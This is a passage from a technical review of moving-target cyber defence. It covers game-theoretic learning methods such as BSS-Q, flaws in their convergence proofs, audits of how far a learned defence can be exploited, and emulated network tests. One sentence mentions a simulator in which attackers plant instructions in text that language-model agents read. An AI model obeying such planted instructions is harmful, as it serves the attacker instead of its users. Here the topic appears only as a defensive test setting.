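The value of a state depends on how attackers respond to the probabilities with which the defender chooses its actions, so the learning algorithm solves a Stackelberg game to find that value. Sengupta and Kambhampati solve the game with the mixed-integer program of Paruchuri and colleagues.

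Only one type acts in each step, but the program has to solve the game for all of them, because a new policy for the defender can change every type's best response. Suppose half the attackers have only exploit a, and that early in training the tables list the damage from a on configuration A as 0.5 for both types. Suppose also that the other entries are correct and future rewards don't count. The best commitment then runs A two-thirds of the time, and the attackers with both exploits break the tie between them by using a, which looks almost harmless.

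Several encounters with attackers who have only exploit a then raise the estimated damage for that type to 6. The defender's best strategy is now to stay on B, which has an estimated loss of 2 instead of 2.17. Attackers with both exploits should respond by using b, although the program hasn't met one in the meantime. If it updated only the type it had just met, it would keep training against an outdated response from the other type.

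The program simulates the attacker because learning takes far more attacks than a defender could safely collect from real intruders, and because the update in step 5 needs the attacker's reward, which a real intruder wouldn't disclose. The defender could infer that reward from its own loss in a zero-sum game, but not in a general-sum game, so someone still has to specify what each attack is worth to each type of attacker.

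### Results for the web application

Sengupta and Kambhampati built their simulator with data from the earlier web-application study. It executed no attacks. If the chosen attack should work on the chosen stack, it gave the attacker the vulnerability's impact score from a public scoring system. It based the cost of switching between two stacks on how much they differ. They considered sending real exploits to a running application but left that out of scope.

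They compared BSS-Q with four other methods over six trials, always against attackers who respond optimally:

- A uniform random strategy picks each of the four stacks equally often.
- The earlier study's optimal mix uses the same odds whatever stack is running. It needs all the game's numbers in advance.
- A Bayesian version of EXP-Q learning treats the defender's actions as the arms of a bandit and raises the odds of those that have brought high rewards.
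- Bayesian Nash Q-learning solves for a Nash equilibrium in each state instead of a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Nash Q-learning had not finished a trial after an hour, so it is not included in the comparison. On average, BSS-Q took 151 seconds per trial, the bandit method took 225 seconds, and the strategies that don't learn took 84 seconds.

BSS-Q beat the uniform strategy in all four states. The bandit method matched BSS-Q in two states, where both reached the best policy. In the other two, BSS-Q beat both the bandit method and the earlier optimal mix, which uses only those two stacks.

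The bandit method failed in one state because it kept switching between stacks. Whenever it favoured one, the attackers changed to whatever hurt that stack most, the rewards fell, and the method moved to another. The uniform strategy scored higher there because it had no preference for attackers to exploit.

Apart from any learning, BSS-Q also has an advantage over the earlier mix because it knows the current stack. Li and colleagues had already calculated probabilities that depend on the current configuration, for a single type of attacker, but Sengupta and Kambhampati did not include their method in the experiment. The results therefore don't show how much of BSS-Q's advantage comes from modelling several attacker types and how much from using the current state.

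The size of the scores is also puzzling. In the two states where BSS-Q won, its reward was close to 0, the maximum, whereas the best mix in the earlier study scored −3.25 per move. Using the current state can save switching costs, but it can't reduce the damage below that of the best mix, because the attackers have the same attacks in every state. The two studies therefore probably score damage differently.

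The defender can also score well during training because the simulated attackers haven't yet discovered powerful attacks. In one trial, the defender's reward dropped near episode 70 because two attacker types had found such attacks. An attacker with 269 options needs many tries to find its best one, and until then the defender's policy looks safer than it is.

In a further experiment, switches with higher switching costs were more likely to fail and leave the system where it was, as if the defender had aborted a move that was dropping too many packets. The reward did not include these costs. BSS-Q again beat the uniform strategy, and it beat the bandit method in three of the four states.

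### Results for placing intrusion detectors

The other main experiment is about moving defences around a cloud network. A state records which machine the attacker has reached and with what privileges. The attacker starts with ordinary user access to a directory server, and the game ends when the attacker gains administrator access to the file server. In each of the three earlier states, the defender chooses which intrusion detector to run, or none, and the attacker chooses an exploit.

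If the detector catches the exploit, the defender earns a reward that grows with the effort the exploit took. If not, the attacker advances and the defender loses points for the damage. The defender also loses points for the network capacity, memory or processing power that detectors use. As in the web application, all these numbers came from vulnerability scores and a model of the network.

This game has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't test how BSS-Q handles unknown types. Over ten trials of 100 episodes, BSS-Q beat the uniform strategy and the bandit method in at least one of the three states. The bandit method scored consistently low in two states. Nash Q-learning, which is fast enough for this smaller game, did slightly worse than BSS-Q in one state and about the same in the others. Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute Nash Q-learning's lower score to the game's several Nash equilibria,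 which can lead the learner away from the best one.

### A gap in the convergence proof

Sengupta and Kambhampati also offer a proof that BSS-Q converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It follows the usual argument for Q-learning, which shows that the update is a contraction. This means that updating any two sets of Q-tables reduces the largest difference between their entries to at most γ times its size, so repeated updates bring any starting table to the same final values. Ordinary Q-learning has this property because the largest entry in a state can't change by more than the entry that changes most.

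With two players, however, a tiny change in the tables can greatly change the solution of the game in a state, and the proof does not account for this for either player.

Sengupta and Kambhampati define the attacker's value for the next state as the most the attacker could earn over all the defender's strategies, but the attacker doesn't choose the defender's strategy. In the two-configuration game, their formula gives 8, which the attacker earns only if the defender always runs B. At the equilibrium, the attacker earns 2.67.

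The example with two types shows why the argument then fails. When the share of attackers with only exploit a is exactly 2/7, the defender loses the same whether it runs A two-thirds of the time or never. The slightest change in the defender's own Q-values determines which it does. The value for attackers with both exploits then jumps between 2.67 and 8, although none of their Q-values has changed.

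The proof for the defender compares two sets of tables while assuming that the attackers respond in the same way under both. But those responses depend on the attackers' Q-values, which also change during learning. Suppose two exploits are worth the same to an attacker, but the defender loses 1 from one and 10 from the other. The attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, so the defender expects to lose 1. If the attacker's estimated value for the more harmful exploit rises by 0.01, the attacker prefers it and the defender's loss jumps to 10. If the update were a contraction, the loss would change by less than 0.01.

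The update is therefore not a contraction in general, so the convergence proof fails. The algorithm may still converge in particular games, and other work on stochastic Stackelberg games helps identify which ones.

### When a policy that ignores the past is good enough

BSS-Q looks for a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Sengupta and Kambhampati cite a 2012 paper for this restriction. The original version of that paper contained a theorem that stationary policies are always enough, but the theorem is false. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) withdrew it in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* and published a counterexample from Vincent Conitzer.

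In the counterexample, the follower first chooses between a harmful action, which gives it a tiny reward and the leader a huge loss, and a harmless one, which gives both players nothing. The leader then chooses whether to punish the follower, without losing anything itself. A leader with a stationary policy can't make the punishment depend on what the follower did, so the follower always takes the harmful action. If the leader remembers what the follower did, it can threaten to punish only the harmful action, and the follower avoids it. The leader's loss from ignoring the past can be arbitrarily large.

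Stationary policies can be insufficient even when transitions are very simple, as they are in this game, where neither player influences the next state. In the web-application game, too, a defender who could detect attacks and credibly threaten to retaliate might do better than with any policy BSS-Q can represent.

Planning with memory is possible but takes a lot of computation. The method in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) tracks every situation that the follower's possible responses could have led to, and works out the follower's best response only when the leader's plan is complete. On a three-step benchmark taken from Vorobeychik and Singh, it scored 0 with memory and −1,000 with stationary policies. On a six-step version of a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue, planning scored 4.67 with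 or without memory, while solving the game backwards, one stage at a time, scored 1. Memory also made no difference on the patrolling benchmark, where every method scored 0. The longest games in these tests had six steps, and one run took 208 seconds.

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding the best stationary commitment, which uses no memory, is NP-hard for any discount factor above zero. The problem is also NP-hard for a leader who remembers any fixed number of past steps.

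Sometimes no stationary policy is best from every starting state. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) describes a game with two states in which the leader earns 1 for each step that the follower stays in the same state. The follower gains a little by moving to the other state, so the leader has to threaten a penalty there. If the game starts in state 1, the leader should put the penalty in state 2, and vice versa. With a discount factor of 0.8, this earns the leader a total of 5, while putting the penalty in the starting state earns 4. A defender who knows where the game will start can choose the best policy for that state.

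### When solving one state at a time works

BSS-Q solves a separate game in each state, using its current estimates of future rewards. If it converges, it reaches a fixed point, a set of values that the procedure no longer changes. Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, studied whether such a fixed point exists, whether value iteration (repeatedly re-solving every state) reaches it, and whether it is the equilibrium the leader wants.

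They proved that all three hold when the follower considers only immediate rewards, or when the leader alone controls which state comes next. The web-application game meets the second condition, because the next stack depends only on the defender's choice. An attack affects the attacker's immediate reward but not the next state, so even an attacker who cares about future rewards can choose the attack with the highest immediate reward. A stationary equilibrium therefore exists in this game, and value iteration finds it if the defender knows the rewards. This makes BSS-Q's good results there less surprising. But BSS-Q updates the entries for different attacks at different times, so until the estimates settle, one attack can look better than another only because its entry uses a more recent estimate of future rewards.

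The detector game meets neither condition, since a successful exploit takes the attacker to a new state and the attacker values future rewards. Bucarey and colleagues show what can go wrong in such games. In one of their examples, the follower can stay in a state where it earns 1 per step and the leader earns nothing, or move to a state that is better for the leader. If the leader commits to making the first state worse for the follower a third of the time, the follower no longer has a reason to stay. This policy has a value of 0.67 for the leader from that state when the leader's discount factor is 1/4.

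Solving one state at a time gives the leader 0 instead. It treats the follower's future reward for staying as fixed, although the leader's own policy would lower that reward. When the leader's discount factor is above 1/3, the procedure has no fixed point and its values cycle forever. In another example, a fixed point exists and is the right equilibrium, but value iteration starting from zero never reaches it.

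Kudo and Akimoto explain this in general. At a fixed point, the follower's strategy is its best response to the leader's policy. But the leader's policy is the best one only against a follower who would judge every alternative by the same fixed future values, and a real follower would revise those values if the leader changed its policy. Kudo and Akimoto propose an algorithm that recomputes the follower's true best response to each candidate policy and accepts a new policy only if the leader's value doesn't fall in any state. The algorithm may stop before it reaches the best policy. It also requires the transitions and the follower's responses to be known, whereas BSS-Q tries to learn them.

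Zero-sum games are much easier to solve. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022) proved in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* that the games they study always have a stationary equilibrium that is optimal from every state, and that value iteration finds it in polynomial time. The sudden jumps described above can't happen in zero-sum games, because two exploits worth the same to the attacker also do the defender the same harm. But moving-target defence is usually a general-sum game, so these guarantees rarely apply.

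### Attackers outside the assumed types

The BSMG handles uncertainty about which type will attack, but it assumes that the defender knows every type and how common each is. In *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks*, Li and Zheng (2022) relax this assumption with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on many tasks (here, different attackers) so that it can adapt to a new one after a few trials.

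Li and Zheng describe an attacker by its success rate on each configuration, the loss it causes there, and its rule for choosing targets. In each step, the defender picks the next configuration and the attacker guesses which one it will be. If the guess is correct, the attack succeeds at the attacker's rate for that configuration. At the end of the step, the attacker learns the configuration, and the defender learns whether an attack succeeded and repairs any damage.

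If the attacker knows how likely the defender is to move to each configuration, its best target is the one with the highest expected loss, which is that probability times the attack's success rate times the loss if it succeeds. The program can calculate this response directly, so it needs to learn only the defender's policy. In this model the attacker gains what the defender loses to attacks, and switching costs don't depend on the attacker. The equilibrium policy therefore limits the defender's loss against any attacker with the assumed success rates and losses, even one that behaves irrationally. This limit isn't guaranteed if those numbers are wrong.

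The program trains in a simulator. In each of 100 rounds, it samples 20 attackers and copies the shared policy for each. It updates each copy ten times against its attacker, then moves the shared policy towards the updated copies. After training, a few more updates can turn the shared policy into a good defence against many different attackers. Once deployed, the program keeps updating this policy with the losses it observes from real attacks.

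Li and Zheng tested the method on a web system that could run Python or PHP, with a protected or an unprotected database. They took success rates and losses for a mainstream hacker and a database hacker from public vulnerability scores. They trained one version of the program against these two attackers and another against attackers with random success rates and losses, so the second version had probably never been trained against the test attackers. For comparison, they trained an equilibrium policy against the mainstream hacker alone.

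Against the mainstream hacker, both versions came close to that equilibrium policy after 100 steps of adaptation. Against the database hacker, both versions lost far less than the equilibrium policy. The version that had practised against the database hacker soon learned to stay on a configuration with a protected database, where this attacker can do nothing. As in the example with two types, the best response to a limited attacker was to stop moving. Adapting the trained policy was about ten times faster than training one from scratch.

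The comparison shows that a defence designed for one attacker can fail against another, a problem that also motivated the BSMG. It doesn't show that adapting works better than planning for several attacker types, because Li and Zheng didn't test a policy trained on a mixture of both hackers.

Adaptation also gives an attacker a reason to mislead the defender. In the two-configuration game, an attacker with both exploits could use only exploit a while the defender adapts. The defender would conclude that B is safe and stay in B. The attacker could then use exploit b in every period until the defender adapted again, earning 8 per period instead of 2.67, while the defender lost 4 instead of 1.33.

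## Checking how far a learned strategy can be exploited

Double Oracle trains the defender against attackers that the same program produces. A defence can score well against all of them and still have a weakness that none of them found. A defender can search for such weaknesses in the simulator, where a successful attack does no harm.

### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a pair of strategies is the most that either player could gain by changing strategy alone. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, define it as the larger of two gains. If s is the defender's strategy, t is the attacker's, and u is a player's average payoff,

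attacker's gain = (max over t′ of u_A(s, t′)) − u_A(s, t)

defender's gain = (max over s′ of u_D(s′, t)) − u_D(s, t)

exploitability = the larger of the two gains

At a Nash equilibrium both gains are 0. In the three-server game, suppose the defender always protects X and the attacker always attacks X. The defender loses nothing and can't improve. The attacker earns 0 but could earn 3 by attacking Y, so the exploitability is 3.

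In a general-sum game, low exploitability doesn't guarantee a small loss. At the Nash equilibrium of the two-configuration game, exploitability is 0 and the defender loses 2.86. But both exploits earn the attacker the same amount at that equilibrium, so the attacker could use exploit a every time without earning less, and the defender would then lose 6.67. An audit should therefore train some attackers to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the defender's loss. The defender's own gain matters less in an audit, because an attacker can't use it.

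### Training new attackers against a frozen defender

The ten-server game has too many possible attacks to check one by one. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an attacker against the finished strategy and measuring how much it gains. In small games, where the exact answer is known, the estimate converged to it. In large games, the method learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning to play board games.

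The defender stays frozen during this training, as the opponent does in Double Oracle. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the test to a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker and notes that a small network is enough for this.

The gain of an attacker trained against a defence is a lower bound on how far that defence can be exploited. If the attacker gains 5, the defence is exploitable by at least 5, but an attacker that gains nothing may have trained badly. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) therefore reports the strongest exploiter found for each policy.

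Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) found in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* that how well the attacker is trained can completely change how exploitable a defender appears. They used CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network from a public competition, in which an attacker starts on an office computer and tries to disrupt a critical server. They tested the competition's winning defender and a newer one called KEEP. Both had learned against two scripted attackers, one that heads straight for the server and one that takes over every machine on the way.

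Potteiger and colleagues trained new attackers with two rewards. One was the competition's own, which gives little credit for partial progress. The other rewarded each stage of an attack, such as breaking into the next part of the network. They ran each training four times and kept the best attacker. They also repeated the test with a stealthier exploit, which the defender's monitoring detects 10 percent of the time instead of 95. The table gives the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server.

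| Attacker | Winner, original exploits | Winner, stealthy exploits | KEEP, original exploits | KEEP, stealthy exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with the competition's reward | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Trained with a reward for each stage | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.71 |

The first column is the most worrying. The network and the attacker's options were the same in all three tests, so an attack that worked two-thirds of the time was available from the start. Stopping after the second row would have made the winner look almost unbeatable. KEEP's zeros with the original exploits are better evidence that a defence is hard to exploit, because a stronger attacker also failed, but a still stronger one might succeed.

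Even 0.66 may underestimate how often an attacker can succeed. Potteiger and colleagues also let attackers flood machines with traffic, and the best of these attackers had a success rate of only 0.61 against the winner. An extra option can't hurt an ideal attacker, who can ignore it, so the training must have missed a better strategy.

### How training can stop too early

Poor attacker training also affects the Double Oracle loop. In the three-server game, if the attacker's search fails to find the attack on Y, the loop stops with a defender that always protects X.

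This could happen if attacking Y takes ten steps of preparation before it yields any reward and the attacker's random exploration never completes all ten. The measured exploitability is then 0, although the true figure is 3.

If the search misses a stronger response, the program can't detect the miss, because it uses the same search to add strategies and to decide when to stop. A finished loop therefore always appears to have an exploitability near 0. In DOAR, Lanier and Vorobeychik train each new policy until it converges or for a fixed number of updates, then treat it as the best response.

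More training runs help if each has some chance of finding the attack. If one run in four finds it, four runs all miss it 32 percent of the time, and 20 runs all miss it 0.3 percent of the time. But runs that share a flaw can all miss the attack. In the ten-server game, an attacker with a discount factor of 0.9 does best by leaving even an undefended network alone, so a defender who never reimages anything would get a perfect score against a hundred such attackers.

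An audit should therefore vary the attacker's reward, discount factor and learning algorithm as well as the random seed. Some runs should start from a known attack, or from a position where an attack is already half complete, so that the attacker doesn't have to discover every step by chance.

### Errors in the payoff table

Each entry in Double Oracle's payoff table is an average over simulated games, so it contains some error.

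If every entry in the estimated table is within τ of its true value, an equilibrium of that table is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2τ by switching to another strategy in the table. According to the estimates, switching gains the player nothing. But the true value of the new strategy can be up to τ higher than its estimate, and the true value of the equilibrium strategy can be up to τ lower.

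Suppose simulation estimates the loss from protecting Y against an attack on X at 5.5 when it is really 6, and the loss from protecting X against an attack on Y at 3.5 when it is really 3. All other entries are correct, so τ is 0.5. The program then protects X 61 percent of the time instead of 67, and the attacker attacks X 39 percent of the time instead of 33. In the true game, the attacker could gain 0.31 by always attacking X, and the defender could gain 0.19 by always protecting X. The exploitability is the larger of these gains, 0.31, which is well below the limit of 1.

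The limit can be far too pessimistic. If the only error is an estimated loss of 2 instead of 0 when the defender protects Z and the attacker attacks Z, then 2τ is 4, but the answer is still exactly right because neither player uses Z at the equilibrium.

Lanier and colleagues proved a tighter bound that counts each error in proportion to how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned. For the defender it is

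gain ≤ 2 × max over i of Σ t(j) × |error(i, j)|

where t(j) is the probability that the attacker plays strategy j. This gives 0 in the example with Z and 0.61 in the earlier one. They tighten it further by counting only errors that make an alternative look worse than it is or the current strategy look better.

To check an equilibrium, a program needs accurate payoffs only for pairings in which at least one player uses a strategy from the equilibrium. If the players have m and n strategies and use k and l of them in the equilibrium, there are m × l + n × k − k × l such pairings. In the three-server game, this is eight of the nine pairings. If each player has 21 strategies and uses two, it is 80 of 441.

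Their method, regret-weighted payoff sampling, uses this to reduce the number of simulations. It works in four steps:

1. Train three small neural networks on every payoff simulated so far, and use them to predict the rest. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
2. Solve many versions of the game, each with slightly different predictions and a random 80 percent of the strategies, and record how often each strategy appears in the solution.
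3. Score each missing payoff by multiplying how often the two strategies appear by the uncertainty of the prediction.
4. Simulate the payoff with the highest score, or, 15 percent of the time, one chosen at random.

The random choices help because two policies can earn very different payoffs even when the descriptions the networks use for them are similar. Lanier and colleagues proved that any fixed rule that relies only on these descriptions and past results can miss the payoff that matters.

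They first tested the method on synthetic games, where they could calculate the true exploitability. Over 240 runs, the new bounds were four to six times tighter than the standard bound. They then ran twelve rounds of Double Oracle, simulating 5 percent of the payoff table in each round. In a game with simple payoffs, the final exploitability was 0.024 of the payoff range, compared with 0.091 for the best competing method on the same budget. Simulating every payoff gave 0.036 and took three times as many simulated games. In a harder game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, the method reached 0.082 and its best competitor reached 0.222, but simulating every payoff gave a lower exploitability of 0.045.

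The method was also tested on two cyber-defence simulators. One was CyGym, the simulator behind DOAR. The other was a new game in which the machines are language-model agents and the attacker plants instructions in what they read. On both, the method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one new payoff. Choosing payoffs at random, or with the competing method that did best on the synthetic games, required simulating most of the missing payoffs. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the payoffs differed by less than the simulation noise, and all the methods that had enough budget to run any simulations did about equally well.

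These results have two limits. First, the tighter bounds include the true errors, so nobody can calculate them without knowing the true payoffs, although the paper's conclusion suggests otherwise. Second, Lanier and colleagues give a guarantee that needs only simulated payoffs, but it takes many simulated games to be useful. With four games per payoff, it could guarantee only that exploitability in the simple game was below about 0.94 of the payoff range, when the true figure was about 0.02. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.10 would take 8,080 games, and 0.05 would take 32,640, about 18 times as many as simulating the whole table four times.

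The other limit, which matters more for an audit, is that exploitability in the two simulators measures only the gain from switching to another of the six or seven policies already in the table. If the table contained no attack on Y, the best strategy computed from it would still be to protect X for ever, even if every payoff were exact. More accurate payoffs therefore cannot replace training new attackers.

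### Attackers that the defender has not met

Many researchers test a defence against attackers it did not face in training. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) does this with an extended version of FlipIt, in which a player can also check who controls the resource. In a game of 100 steps, a player gains 1 point for each step in control, and loses 1 for each check and 2 for each attempt to take the resource.

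Researchers trained defenders against five scripted attackers, such as one that moves every four steps and one that moves in bursts of three. One defender trained against each attacker in turn. Others faced a mixture of attackers, chosen either with equal probability or with more weight on those that kept the defender below a target share of control. The researchers then tested the defenders on seven variants of the scripts with different timing.

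| How the defender trained | Average score, training attackers | Average score, new variants | Worst score, new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacker in turn | 23.2 | 14.2 | −19.0 |
| Uniform mixture | 25.8 | 27.2 | −11.0 |
| Weighted mixture, 50 percent target | 31.1 | 32.3 | 4.2 |
| Weighted mixture, 70 percent target | 27.4 | 20.1 | −12.4 |

Cadet and colleagues conclude that the best mixture generalises about twice as well as training on one attacker at a time. But six of the seven variants act less often than the scripts they come from, so they are mostly easier opponents. Every defender scored worst against the exception, which moves in bursts of six instead of three. None of the seven was trained to beat the defender it faced, so the test shows that the best defender tolerates changes in timing but gives little evidence of how far it can be exploited.

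*Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) uses attackers that differ in their goals instead. A ransomware attacker wants to control at least 80 percent of the network, and a spy wants data from one valuable machine. Each type had a defender trained against it alone. Another defender trained against a random alternation of the two, and another learned a separate policy for each type and a rule for switching between them.

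On randomly connected networks of 50 machines, defenders trained against one type of attacker kept some skill against the other, and those trained against both did better on average. But they all lost most of their games, winning at most 31 percent against ransomware and 4.6 percent against the spy. Galinkin and colleagues attribute this partly to their simulated monitoring, which detected only 60 percent of attacks.

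Average scores hid much of this failure. The defender that switched between policies had a mean score of +383 across the two types because each win was worth 5,000. Its mean was −370 when the best and worst quarters of the games were removed.

A defender that tries to recognise its attacker can also fail by misidentifying it. The winner of CAGE Challenge 2 has one policy for each scripted attacker and a rule for choosing between them. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that, against a slower wandering attacker, it picked the policy meant for the direct attacker and did very badly.

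### An audit before deployment

The audit begins by comparing the learned strategy with simple defences. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) includes two, a network with no defence and a defender that acts at random. An audit of moving-target defence needs two more, a good hand-written rule and the best single configuration. The two-configuration game shows why all four are useful. The losses below assume that the attacker knows the odds of each configuration and picks the exploit with the highest expected payoff.

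| Simple defence | Share of time on A | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No movement, left on A | 1 | 10 |
| Best single configuration | 0 | 4 |
| Rule: run each configuration in inverse proportion to its damage | 2/7 | 2.86 |
| Uniform random | 1/2 | 2 |

A learned policy that loses 2.5 would beat three of these but do worse than tossing a coin. The order changes in other games, so the defender can't know in advance which comparison will matter.

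The rest of the audit has five steps:

1. **Freeze the learned defence and train new attackers against it.** Half should maximise their own payoff and half the defender's loss. Train new attackers against each simple defence too, because an attacker that learned to beat one defence may be weak against another.
2. **Use at least 20 attacker runs per defence, and report the strongest.** If one run in ten finds the best attack, five runs miss it 59 percent of the time and 20 runs miss it 12 percent of the time. Replay the strongest attacker in new games, because the best of 20 scores is partly luck.
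3. **Repeat the defender's own training.** A single good policy may be a fluke of its seed. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, leaving out multi-agent work, and found that 58 percent reported no repeated runs. They recommend at least five, and preferably 20 or 50. Report the average and spread across these runs, and audit the policy that will actually run.
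4. **Vary the doubtful numbers.** These include switching costs, the success rate of attacks, the chance of detecting them, the value of each exploit to the attacker and how much the attacker knows about the odds. Halve and double each one, and train new attackers every time. In PoolFlip, making checks 20 times cheaper changed which scripted defence was best.
5. **Record what happens to the system as well as the score.** Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, recommend tracking which machines attackers reach, how often, and where the defender acts. A policy can otherwise earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

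A learned defence should not be deployed if an attacker can make it lose more than the best simple defence loses to its own strongest attacker. An audit can easily miss such an attacker. In the two-configuration game, a policy that runs A 68 percent of the time loses only 1.28 against exploit b, which is better than every simple defence. But exploit a earns the attacker slightly more and makes the defender lose 6.80. An attacker that trains with noisy rewards could easily settle on b. If the strongest attacker found is still improving as the runs continue, the defender should wait for more runs before deciding.

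When an audit finds an attacker that beats the strategy, the defender can also be retrained against it. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the stealthy attacker and the two scripted ones, and the stealthy attacker's success rate fell from 0.71 to 0.08. KEEP's score against the direct scripted attacker fell from −14.9 to −24.9, although that attacker still never disrupted the server. The 0.08 was measured against the same stealthy attacker KEEP had just trained on. A new attacker might find another way in, so the audit has to be repeated after every retraining.

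## Testing moving defences on emulated and running networks

The cyber-defence tests in the previous section ran in simulators, where an attack succeeds whenever the simulator's rules allow it. An emulated network runs real operating systems, servers and exploits on virtual machines or in containers (isolated software packages that share one computer). On an emulated network, a move can arrive late, fail, or cut off a user. Few teams have tested moving-target defence this way, and most of the learned defenders tested on emulated networks isolate machines instead of moving anything.

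### New routes every 10, 20 or 30 seconds

Farhad and colleagues built MTD-Playground in 2026 so that researchers could compare defences on one network under the same attacks. The network has four programmable switches and five hosts: the attacker, a public web server, an internal application server, a database and a user's workstation. Every 10, 20 or 30 seconds, a central controller picks a new route at random between each pair of hosts. The controller keeps to this fixed schedule whatever the attacker does, so its policy is neither learned nor derived from solving a game. The attacker also follows a set plan.

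In all three intrusions, the attacker must move from the web server to the application server, then to the database, and copy the data out. In the first, a flaw lets the attacker run its own code on the web server, and it must then scan for each of the next two machines. The second uses server-side request forgery, which makes the web server send requests on the attacker's behalf and removes one of those scans. The third starts with a stolen password. Each cell gives the reported share of attacks that succeed and the time a complete attack takes.

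| Way in | No movement | Every 30 s | Every 20 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the web server | 100%, 63 s | 54%, 90 s | 36%, 109 s | 4%, 311 s |
| Forged requests | 100%, 43 s | 73%, 63 s | 60%, 75 s | 20%, 210 s |
| Stolen password | 100%, 63 s | 64%, 84 s | 49%, 95 s | 16%, 160 s |

The controller's processor load rose from 7.6 percent with fixed routes to 11.2 percent when routes changed every 30 seconds and 14.9 percent when they changed every 10. Its memory use rose from 21 percent to 31 and 37 percent at the same intervals. Requests from outside took 9.1 milliseconds to reach the web server at the 10-second interval, compared with 5.2 on the static network. Between the application server and the database, the delay fell from 0.69 to 0.30 milliseconds and the network carried up to 31 percent more data. Farhad and colleagues attribute this improvement to shorter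 routes, but their results list two hops on every route with and without the defence. No service went down in ten runs.

### Where the success rates come from

Farhad and colleagues did not count successful attacks. They calculated the success rates from a formula. Suppose the routes change every T seconds and the attacker needs w seconds to scan for a machine and exploit it. If the attacker starts at a random moment, it finishes before the next change with probability

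valid share = (T − w) / T, or 0 if w is longer than T

The success rate of an attack that needs two successful scans is the square of this share. In the first scenario, w is 8 seconds, with 3 for the scan and 5 for the exploit. With a change every 10 seconds, the share is 0.2 and the success rate is 0.04. The forged requests need only one scan, so their success rate is 0.2. A stolen password saves 2 seconds, which raises the share to 0.4 and the success rate to 0.16.

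The formula reproduces all nine success rates for the moving network, and Farhad and colleagues confirm in the paper's appendix that they computed the rates this way. Ten runs could not have produced a rate of 4 percent.

The results therefore depend on w, whose value Farhad and colleagues assumed. They tried values from 5 to 11 seconds. The table applies the formula to the first scenario over a wider range of w.

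| Attacker's window, w | Every 30 s | Every 20 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 87% | 81% | 64% |
| 5 s | 69% | 56% | 25% |
| 8 s (the paper's choice) | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| 20 s | 11% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker with a 2-second window would succeed 64 percent of the time against the fastest schedule. To bring that back down to 4 percent, the defender would have to change routes every 2.5 seconds. The last row is closer to what happened on the test network, where each scan took at least 15 seconds on fixed routes. Adding 5 seconds for the exploit gives a 20-second window, and the formula then predicts that changing routes every 20 seconds stops every attack. The same schedule on the same network can therefore look nearly useless or nearly perfect depending on the length of the attacker's window, which nobody measured.

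The formula also assumes that a new route makes everything the attacker has learned useless, although the servers' addresses and software flaws stay the same. Legitimate connections survived every route change, and an attacker who has already found the application server might often be able to continue too. Only counting real attacks would show how often a route change stops one.

The completion times come from a similar calculation, which divides the total scanning time by the valid share and adds the time to copy the data. For the first scenario at 10 seconds, this gives 60.7 / 0.2 + 7.5, or about 311 seconds. The 60.7 seconds is the scanning time with routes changing every 30 seconds. Farhad and colleagues also used it for the static network, where scans took only 48 seconds, so their figure of 63 seconds for an undefended network should be about 50.

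Dividing by the valid share means assuming that the attacker scans again whenever a change makes its information out of date. Such an attacker always gets in eventually, after a little over five minutes on average. The 4 percent applies to an attacker who tries once.

Even some of the apparent measurements are doubtful. On all three routes, scan times at the 10-second interval are 1.02 times those at the 30-second interval, the variation in response times is 1.5 times as large, and the delays are about 1.25 times as long. Separate measurements rarely give such consistent ratios, so the figures for the shorter intervals may be scaled from the 30-second ones.

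Farhad and colleagues also divide an index of disruption to the attacker by an index of cost to the defender, and report a ratio of 3.76 for the first scenario at a 10-second interval. They calculated the cost index from the load and delays at 30 seconds and used the same value, 1.049, for every interval. With the 10-second figures, the cost index would be about 1.23 and the ratio would fall to about 3.2. The defence still looks worthwhile by this measure, but the measure doesn't include the success rates.

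These results are hard to check against earlier work. Farhad and colleagues surveyed 15 studies of moving-target defence in networks with a central controller. Seven gave figures for attack success and four for completion time. Nine measured how accurate the attacker's information was, but they defined accuracy in different ways. Only three reported how much data the network could carry. All 15 discussed the load on the controller, but none measured its processor or memory use. Each team built its own test network, so it is unclear whether a difference between two results comes from the defence or the network.

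### Learning which defence to use on a physical sensor

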